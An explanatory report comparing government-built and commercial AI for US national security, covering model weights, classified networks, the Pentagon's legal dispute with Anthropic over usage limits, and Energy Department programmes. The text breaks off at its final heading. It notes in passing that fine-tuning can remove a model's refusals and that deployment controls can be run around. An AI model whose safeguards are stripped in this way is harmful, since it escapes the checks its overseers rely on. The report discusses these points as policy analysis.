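# Government-built AI for national security: how its safety and oversight rules compare with those for commercial AI

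## What counts as a government-built AI system?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in defence, intelligence and nuclear weapons work. Some train their own models. Others adapt a model that anyone can download, have a company install its model on government computers, or buy access to a commercial product. A government-built system is one that a government trained itself, or that it customised and controls. A commercial model used under licence does not count, even if intelligence analysts use it every day.

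Most AI safety practice has developed around companies, especially those making frontier models. RAND, an American research organisation, defines these as models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. When a company releases such a model, it commonly publishes a system card, which reports test results and basic facts about the model's training and limitations. Many companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Typically, a company commits to tightening security and monitoring use more closely if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or nuclear weapons. Most of this is voluntary, though the European Union and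 California now require some of it by law. Outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies keep to their frameworks.

### Training, weights and deployment

Much of the recent debate concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A language model contains a vast set of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in reply to the text it receives. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

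Fine-tuning comes next and costs far less. The developer trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of material to give it specialist knowledge or change how it behaves. For example, further training on radiological images makes a general model better at reading them. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who later has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

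Deployment means putting the model into use. Developers add other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests. They may keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions through a software connection called an API. They may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or deliver a copy to a single customer. The choice affects safety because filters are separate from the weights, so a customer that runs a model on its own machines can also help decide, subject to its contract, which filters run alongside it.

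Plenty of military AI is much narrower than a general-purpose language model. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with one task, finding objects of interest in drone video. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee that analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching those feeds. Maven's image-recognition models searched the footage and alerted an analyst when something appeared. Testers can check a system like this against pictures whose contents they already know and count the errors. They have no comparable list of right answers for a language model that will answer almost any question.

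The two kinds of AI now appear in the same product. Maven has grown into a platform with more than 50,000 users, and it includes language models. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the language model Claude sat "on top" of existing software, behaved more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Whether "the targeting AI" is government-built may therefore have a different answer for the image recogniser, the chatbot and the platform that joins them.

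### Four degrees of state involvement

State involvement runs from training a model outright to renting one. At each degree, control over the system falls to different people.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who chooses the training data | Who can change it or switch it off | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model from scratch | The government | The government | The government | Government staff; outsiders only if the government publishes |
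| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | The government holds its own version; anyone can download the original | The original developer, then the government for fine-tuning | The government | Anyone, for the original; government staff, for the new version |
| Having a company customise its model for government-controlled computers | Both, each with a copy | The company, with government material in the later stages | The government can switch off its copy; changes usually need the company | The company, and government staff as far as the contract allows |
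| Licensing a commercial product | The company | The company | The company; the government can stop using it | The company; others can test how it behaves |

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, trains some AI models itself. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a factsheet from April 2026, describes specialised models for materials, chemistry, physics and other fields, which the department is adapting and training on data from its simulations and experiments. They are part of the Genesis Mission, a programme begun in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The department has about as much control over these models as a government can have, but they are built for scientific prediction, not for general use like ChatGPT. The department builds on frontier models from American companies for general reasoning.

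Stanley made a similar argument for the military in his testimony. Private capital spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion in 2025, and he argued that the Pentagon should "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. He also described planned government computing centres large enough to train models on classified data, which could shift the balance between commercial and government-built AI.

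An open-weight model gives a government a permanent copy that the original developer cannot recall. In its launch notice for Genesis-Science-1, its first open-weight model, the Department of Energy (2026) invited teams to fine-tune versions for particular scientific fields or "mission needs". The department runs the process for selecting outside data contributions, and its laboratories supply expertise. The company Arcee explains in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it secured the computing power and will do the training. One could fairly call the result a government model, a company model or a joint one.

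Genesis-Science-1 should also be unusually easy to examine for a government-branded model, because the Department of Energy plans to release its weights with a technical report. Reflection AI, another company that promotes open weights, has agreed to supply models to the national laboratories. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the argument for the deal: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." But if an agency fine-tunes Genesis-Science-1 on secret material and keeps the new weights, outsiders will be able to examine only the original model.

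The clearest case of a company's model on a government's machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reported that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models. The laboratory installed o3 on its supercomputer Venado. OpenAI cannot alter this copy or turn it off remotely because Los Alamos keeps its computers off the wider internet. But OpenAI made all the decisions about the model's general training.

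This case meets only half the definition of a state-built system. The announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) covers running o3, not retraining it, so the government controlled its copy but may not have customised it. Other government projects do plan customisation. The Energy Department's factsheet lists frontier models tuned for its own needs and for those of the agency in charge of the warheads. ScatterAI's *Pentagon Plans to Open Classified Data Vaults to Commercial AI Trainers* (2026), a newsletter article relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a similar Pentagon plan under which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data inside secure facilities.

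GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, is at the commercial end of the range and had over 1.2 million users by May 2026. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that ChatGPT became available there in August, alongside Google's Gemini, after months of security testing. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the portal's models as "government-tuned", so even here the line between commercial and government-built is not sharp. Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, chose something in between in May 2024. According to Sandia Lab News, it set up a separate ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud, rather than simply buying a corporate licence, so that staff could ask sensitive but unclassified questions.

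A company that keeps a model's weights can veto the model's use. OpenAI's agreement to serve the Pentagon's classified networks confines its models to the cloud. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security lead, presented this as a safeguard because a model available only through the cloud cannot go directly into a weapon or sensor. But the arrangement also leaves the customer at risk of losing access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had worried that the AI company Anthropic might cut off access after a military raid. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who now sells AI to the public sector, told Defense One that defence organisations want "control over the model, the data, and the infrastructure it runs on". Giving the government the weights removes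 the risk of a shutdown, but also removes whatever protection the company's veto gave.

### Classified information and national security systems

Classification is an official marking that restricts who may see information because its release could harm national security. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order of the damage a leak could do. To open a file, a reader must have clearance to the right level and also need that particular information for the job, a rule that divides secrets into compartments. For example, an analyst working on Iraq should not have access to covert sources' reports about China's military (Fortune, 2026).

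Language models make it hard to keep information compartmentalized. Training blends all the material into one set of weights, so a model trained on many compartments might repeat the contents of one to a user cleared only for another. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant holds all of an agency's secrets. An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but it would then have more models to test and maintain.

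Networks have security levels too. The Pentagon's tiers for classified work are Impact Levels 6 and 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) mentioned in its coverage of new AI contracts. This secrecy makes systems harder to check, because an independent tester needs a clearance before touching the system and may then be unable to publish the results.

A national security system is a different legal category, which matters in the United States because agencies handle such systems under separate rules. Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines it as an information system used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, that meets either of two tests. A system meets the first if its function involves intelligence activities, national security cryptography, command of military forces or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, or if it is critical to directly fulfilling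 a military or intelligence mission. That last category excludes routine business systems, and the text reproduced by NIST, the US standards agency, lists payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. A system meets the second test if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Neither test depends on who trained the model. Los Alamos shows how little the builder matters, since a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the government. A commercial model and a government-trained one would both be part of a national security system if they did the same intelligence work on the same classified network. Either could fall outside the definition if an agency used it only to process payroll on an ordinary network.

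### Builder, purpose or secrecy

Saying that the government is "building" AI can obscure these differences. In March 2026, a Pentagon official named Stanley said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments", according to *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (Curry, 2026). He described only the environments as government-owned. But coverage that month gave the impression that the Pentagon was making its own language models. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), for example, reported that it was working to develop alternatives to Anthropic's tools. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their technology on classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, military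 users of Maven were trying newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

The two readings raise different safety questions. If the Pentagon had trained its own model, the questions would be what dangerous capabilities it tested for, who could stop the project, and whether anything like a safety framework bound it. For OpenAI's model on a Pentagon network, the company has already published its framework and tested the commercial version, so the question is whether those commitments and results still hold for the military's copy, particularly once someone has fine-tuned it or changed its filters.

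When a government's AI system faces a different standard from a commercial one, the cause could be who built it, what it is for, or how secret it is. These causes are easy to confuse because they often change together. Los Alamos ran o3 on its Venado machine for a range of scientific research until August 2025, when it moved the machine to a classified network for weapons work and cut off some of the earlier projects. The model's builder stayed the same, but its purpose and secrecy changed at once, so this case alone isn't enough to tell which of the two would explain a change in the rules.

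A system's builder, purpose and level of secrecy don't always go together. Genesis-Science-1 has government backing, a civilian scientific purpose and public weights, while GenAI.mil gives military staff access to company models on an unclassified network. If standards depend on the builder, OpenAI's published commitments should still apply to o3 at Los Alamos, but a model that the laboratory trained itself would have no such commitments. If they depend on purpose, ChatGPT would be treated differently when it drafts a travel claim than when it helps to choose a target. If they depend on secrecy, a harmless scheduling tool on a classified network could get less outside scrutiny than a weapons system whose existence and tests are public.

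## Why do governments build rather than buy?

Governments and commercial customers want different things from AI, even when they use versions of the same model. Since March 2025, for example, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security work. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon made public details of how Claude Gov differs from the ordinary Claude, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes them.

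Anthropic offers the ordinary Claude to the general public, so it has to assume that some users mean harm. It runs software that monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's users do national security work, and its monitoring is much lighter. The software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Government and commercial users also need a model to refuse different requests. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A scientist there may have a good reason to ask about a dangerous disease, but a company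 can't easily tell that scientist from someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

Companies and militaries also define success and failure differently. A company needs a model that does many things well enough for people to keep paying, and it usually runs the model in a large data centre. A military needs a system that does particular jobs reliably, sometimes on an isolated network, while an enemy tries to disrupt it. A commercial model's mistakes mostly waste its users' time or money, although companies also worry that it could help someone build a weapon. A mistake in targeting can kill civilians, and a system that stops working during an operation can put soldiers at risk. A refusal, which is often the cautious choice for a company, may therefore be a dangerous failure for a military.

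### Reasons to build

Secret data is one reason to build, though it is mainly a reason to run a model on government machines rather than to train one. Commercial models haven't been trained on an agency's intelligence reports or weapons data, and the agency can't send that material to a company's ordinary servers. But once a model is on government machines, staff can give it a secret document to read, or connect it to a searchable archive, without changing its weights. Training on secret material makes more sense when the agency wants the model to learn a skill or body of knowledge it lacks.

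Some users also have to work without an internet connection. A submarine can't rely on a distant data centre, and neither can a base whose communications an enemy is jamming. Here too, the government needs a copy of the weights, which it can get from a company, as with o3 at Los Alamos, or by using an open-weight model.

Governments also want assurance that a vendor won't withdraw or alter a system they depend on. Holding a model's weights gives them that assurance for the current version, but doesn't guarantee access to the next one. AI is improving so quickly that a model installed today may be badly out of date in a year, and the government would then have to go back to the vendor.

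A government that buys AI also has to deal with the vendor's usage rules. Companies forbid some uses in their contracts and train their models to refuse others. A government that trains its own model can decide, within the law, which uses to allow and which requests the model should refuse. One that fine-tunes an open-weight model can remove the refusals, though the original developer's licence may still limit how the government uses the model.

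Independence from foreign suppliers matters less to the United States than to countries such as Britain, France or India, because many of the leading AI companies are American. A vendor has to obey its own government. In February 2026, the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Other countries that rely on an American model have to consider what the US government might order the company to do.

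### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

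In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not have prevented the uses that worried Anthropic.

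On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. The Pentagon had also become worried after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the department had used Claude.

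Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate. The California court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

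Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here".

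Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, at an early stage of the case. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

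### Two courts, two laws

In her full ruling, issued on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the first law, Section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. In her view, Congress had written that law for covert attacks, not for a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

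The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. The majority held that a supplier can do this without a bad motive. By training Claude to refuse some tasks, Anthropic was controlling what the model would do for the Pentagon, and the company's restrictions had already blocked government users' requests more than once.

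Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant hostile and deceptive acts. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, agreed with her. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the majority turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors.

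These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagree more clearly about why the government acted. Lin found that the government wanted to punish a critic, while the majority found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

The courts also drew different conclusions about Anthropic's influence over Claude once the Pentagon has it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using systems that "remain trapped in amber". Both points seem right. The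 Pentagon can reject an update it distrusts, but if it keeps doing so it will be left with an old model.

That problem would arise with any outside developer. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. If the worry is about who trains the next version, the Pentagon could remove it only by training its own models. Instead, it has turned to vendors that accept its terms.

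The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, and that they need to know beforehand whether their tools will work. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic argued that it had based its limits on what it knew about its model's failures, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

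Anthropic's offer bears on whether the designation was necessary. If the only problem was Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon could have ended the contract. The government replied that ending the contract would leave Claude in its other contractors' systems. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude. Lin was less persuaded, because ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to provide ways to handle risky subcontractors.

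On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless a court rules otherwise.

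### Who owns the Maven Smart System?

A government that pays a company to build a system doesn't necessarily own the result. One example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command platform that grew out of Project Maven. Google was the project's main industrial partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that taxpayers funded the platform's development, but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

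The platform uses AI tools to turn data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web into targeting recommendations. US forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Its tools include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Pentagon could replace Claude and still depend on Palantir for the software around it. Public funding and military use therefore don't make a system government-built unless the government also obtained the right to run and change the software without the company. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over such rights in late 2025.

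### Should the government rebuild its own capacity?

Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies is part of a much older problem. During the Second World War, government planners set the prices and allocated the materials for American weapons production. From the late 1970s the government increasingly outsourced the development of technology, and lost much of its ability to build and maintain systems. Officials expected competition to cut costs, but after the Cold War the defence industry merged into a few dominant firms and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop and maintain key parts of its AI, especially the data systems that models learn from. They accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first, and they still want the government to buy some commercial technology.

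Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the United States should instead use its buying power to get better terms from AI companies. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (June 2026), he writes that the country is a major customer for a technology that it "cannot replicate". The government would hire several rival companies so that none became indispensable, forbid them to disable or change a system without approval, and test their models itself. He sees this approach in NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 directive on national security AI.

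For frontier models, the evidence on cost favours Nguyen. Developing a leading model from scratch costs more than the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic over two years. The United States could afford this once, but to keep up it would have to do it repeatedly, in competition with companies that together invest far more than that in AI infrastructure every year. The Pentagon's planned computing centres for training on classified data may narrow the gap in computing power, but they won't by themselves supply the people who know how to train a frontier model. Even the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's best-known scientific laboratories, is relying on Arcee to train Genesis-Science-1 and provide the computing power.

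These costs apply much less to the parts of the system that Toh and Mullins most want to bring back under public control. To organise its own battlefield data or maintain the software that analysts use, a government needs engineers and contracts that give it the right to change what it paid for, but it doesn't need a hundred thousand specialised chips. The Maven case supports their argument here, because the government funded the platform and still has to license it.

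Hiring several vendors may also protect the government less than Nguyen hopes. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems, despite the Pentagon's agreements with other companies. In October they thought it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. A second supplier helps in an emergency only if someone has already connected its model to the military's software and tested it there.

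In practice, the two proposals overlap. Nguyen wants Congress to fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation, because a ban on hidden changes does little if the government can't detect them. Toh and Mullins want many of the same skills so that the government can maintain its own systems. Both proposals would require the government to hire people who understand AI well enough to find faults that a vendor has missed or not disclosed.

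## What has the United States built?

The US government trains some specialised scientific models itself, but companies make the chatbots that its military uses most. The table groups the main programmes by the four degrees of state involvement. "Confirmed" means the government or a company involved has described the work publicly, and "reported" means the information comes from the press.

| Programme | Degree of state involvement | Status |
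|---|---|---|
| The Energy Department's specialised scientific models | Training from scratch, and adapting existing models | Confirmed |
| The Energy Department's tuned frontier models | Either fine-tuning open-weight models or having companies customise theirs | Confirmed as a project; the choice of models is unclear |
| Genesis-Science-1 | A company trains it with government help; anyone can fine-tune it after release | Confirmed; still in development in August 2026 |
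| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | A company's model on government-controlled computers | Confirmed; any customisation is unknown |
| NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and CENTGPT, chatbots from small military teams | In-house software, probably around existing models | Confirmed |
| GenAI.mil | Licensing commercial products | Confirmed |
| Military models trained on classified data | Having companies customise their models | Reported as a plan |
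| Intelligence agencies' own models | Unclear | Unknown |

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

The Genesis Mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which will let researchers use the Department of Energy's supercomputers, data, instruments and AI models together. Slides from the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* show two main parts. The American Science Cloud supplies computing and data services. The Transformational AI Models Consortium brings together teams that write reusable software for building and evaluating models, including one team for safety and security and another for "AI self improvement".

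The department has awarded $320 million to develop the platform and offered about $294 million more to teams working on its scientific challenges, according to the think tank IFP. The total might pay for one or two leading language models, but the department has spread it much more widely, with 297 projects in the first year's portfolio (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the money comes from the department's regular budget. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

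The mission's models team has three products. The first is a set of specialised models, including "surrogates", which imitate slow computer simulations. For example, a simulation of a metal part under stress might take a day to run. Researchers can run it for many designs, then train a model to predict the result from the design. The model gives an approximate answer in seconds, so researchers can try thousands of designs and save the full simulation for the best ones. The model may be badly wrong about a design unlike those it was trained on.

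The second product is a set of frontier models tuned for the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency. The department's factsheet doesn't name the models or say who will hold their weights.

The third is a framework for agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out a task over many steps. The department builds the framework and puts American companies' frontier models inside it. These agents are supposed to develop hypotheses, run simulations, carry out experiments and manage production. One agent could therefore combine a company's language model, a surrogate trained by a laboratory and a government-owned machine, but the company's system card would cover only the language model.

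The department also plans a secure catalogue with a card describing each model and agent. These cards resemble the system cards that the companies publish, but the factsheet describes the catalogue as a tool for the department's own staff and contains no commitment to publish the cards.

IFP thinks ready-made language models won't be enough for many of the mission's challenges, so someone will have to build specialised ones. But it notes that companies have led in scientific AI, and it wants the department to consider what each new model would add. It suggests the department could contribute by releasing weights openly, training scientists in AI methods and using knowledge that only the national laboratories have. Asking what a new model would add seems a good test for state-built AI generally. A government has little reason to make a weaker copy of a commercial chatbot, but it may be the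 only organisation able to train a model on its own experiments.

### Genesis-Science-1

The department's most public model is Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with Arcee. Arcee said in July 2026 that the model would have around a trillion parameters and that it would release the model later that year. The company is basing it on the next generation of its Trinity models. The largest earlier Trinity model had 400 billion parameters.

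Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how the company and government scientists divide the work. Arcee selects the training data, trains the model and builds the software around it. Government scientists supply data, choose realistic research tasks, design tests and judge the results. The scientists' material has to pass the department's release review before Arcee can use it, which should keep secrets out of a model that anyone can download.

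Much of the later training will happen in "workbenches" that recreate real research jobs. The model might be given an old program, a simulation that stopped halfway and several conflicting logs. It has to decide which results are reliable and what to run next, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that a researcher can check.

When Department of Energy scientists use the model, it will run approved tools in isolated environments and will not have unrestricted access to government systems. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing power. But these controls are in the surrounding software, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges this and leaves each institution to design and enforce its own controls.

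Arcee makes most of the decisions about training, so the original Genesis-Science-1 will be closer to a commercial model than its government branding suggests. If a national laboratory fine-tuned its own copy, that copy would be a state-built system.

FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* described the model as still under development in August. The Department of Energy asked the first outside contributors to deliver their material by 14 September, for use in the later stages of training. Arcee would then have had only three and a half months to use that material, test the result and publish it to meet its target of a 2026 release.

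### AI for nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. One week after Trump's order, it asked companies, universities and think tanks how they could help it use AI. This was a request for information, which agencies use to gather ideas before deciding what to buy. The NNSA (2025) announcement lists four topics: developing and running AI on classified systems, preparing data for training, building and improving models, and arranging partnerships. The stated aims include "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines".

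The NNSA also said it wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". It did not define the phrase, which would cover both a surrogate model that retrains itself on new simulation results and a system that helps design its own successor. The second could become more capable in ways its developers did not expect, so it would need much closer supervision.

Seven of the 26 scientific challenges that the Energy Department published for the Genesis Mission concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are defensive, such as detecting a possible nuclear attack, tracing the origin of radioactive material, or searching satellite images for signs of smuggling. Others concern the American arsenal, where AI would search records of old weapons tests, help run experiments on how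 weapons behave, and speed up the handover from warhead designers to manufacturers.

None of this puts AI in charge of launching weapons. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants that. He was more worried that officials would treat AI as an "oracle" when they assess a possible attack. A false warning from a trusted system could be dangerous even if a person makes the final decision.

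Routine work also carries risks. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes a plan for language models and agents to read safety requirements, automate safety analyses and write work plans for nuclear facilities. A convincing but wrong analysis could put workers at risk. The plan calls for software to test the AI's output and for logs of what it did, but these will help only if staff have time to check the test results and logs.

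The department has been much more open about its civilian projects than about its weapons work. It invited public applications for the civilian challenges and published the size of the awards, while the NNSA is handling the security challenges through what the department's slides call "a separate mechanism". The same department runs both, so the difference can be explained by the purpose and secrecy of the work but not by who builds the AI.

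IFP reports that Congress gave the NNSA $115 million for AI. It is less clear what the agency has bought or trained with the money. The best-documented example of a general-purpose model in weapons work is still o3 at Los Alamos, a model trained by OpenAI rather than the government.

### From home-made chatbots to GenAI.mil

The military's own staff built some of its first chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in 2024 on the military's unclassified network. Collen Roller, who led the project, described his team as "literally three guys", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*. The team expected only their colleagues at the laboratory to use it, but demand spread through the Air Force and then to other parts of the military.

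CamoGPT came from soldiers whom the Army had sent to Carnegie Mellon University for master's degrees in AI. It let users upload documents, ask questions about them and produce summaries or charts. Tens of thousands of people used it, but Colonel Isaac Faber, who had directed the Army's AI centre, called it an experiment to find out what soldiers would do with the technology.

Central Command, which directs US military operations in the Middle East, reused NIPRGPT's code to build CENTGPT for its classified networks. After the Israel-Hamas war began, its staff had far more meetings and reports to handle. Schuyler Moore, then its chief technology officer, said the chatbot was less useful for general summaries than hoped. It was better at writing code and at identifying documents that staff could safely disclose, leaving the difficult cases for people to judge.

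The three-person team probably built the military's chatbot around an existing language model, because three people could not have pre-trained a competitive one. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, has called the early tools "homebrew, bespoke models", which may overstate how much of them the military built. Building the application still gave the military control over who used the chatbot, which documents it could read and when to change it.

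The Pentagon then moved to company models on a much larger scale. It launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok in August 2026. All three are approved to handle sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported the best available figures, which Mazol gave in September 2026. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump's second term began. By September, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher number from a senior official. The number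 of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the system, so the two officials must have used different dates or ways of counting.

The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI system. Mazol spoke of the department's home-made models in the past tense. At the least, a company product has taken over the main role of NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

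Staff can still adapt a company's model to particular jobs, without changing its weights, by creating agents on GenAI.mil. They had created 100,000 by April. The department gained much stronger models by switching, but gave up some control over the models it uses.

A shortage of computing power may yet bring back in-house or specialised models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that AI "is getting put into everything" and that the department lacked the capacity to run it all. He wanted models sized for each job. A small model that sorts maintenance records needs less computing power than a frontier model, and a government team could realistically fine-tune it.

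### What came of the March 2026 statement?

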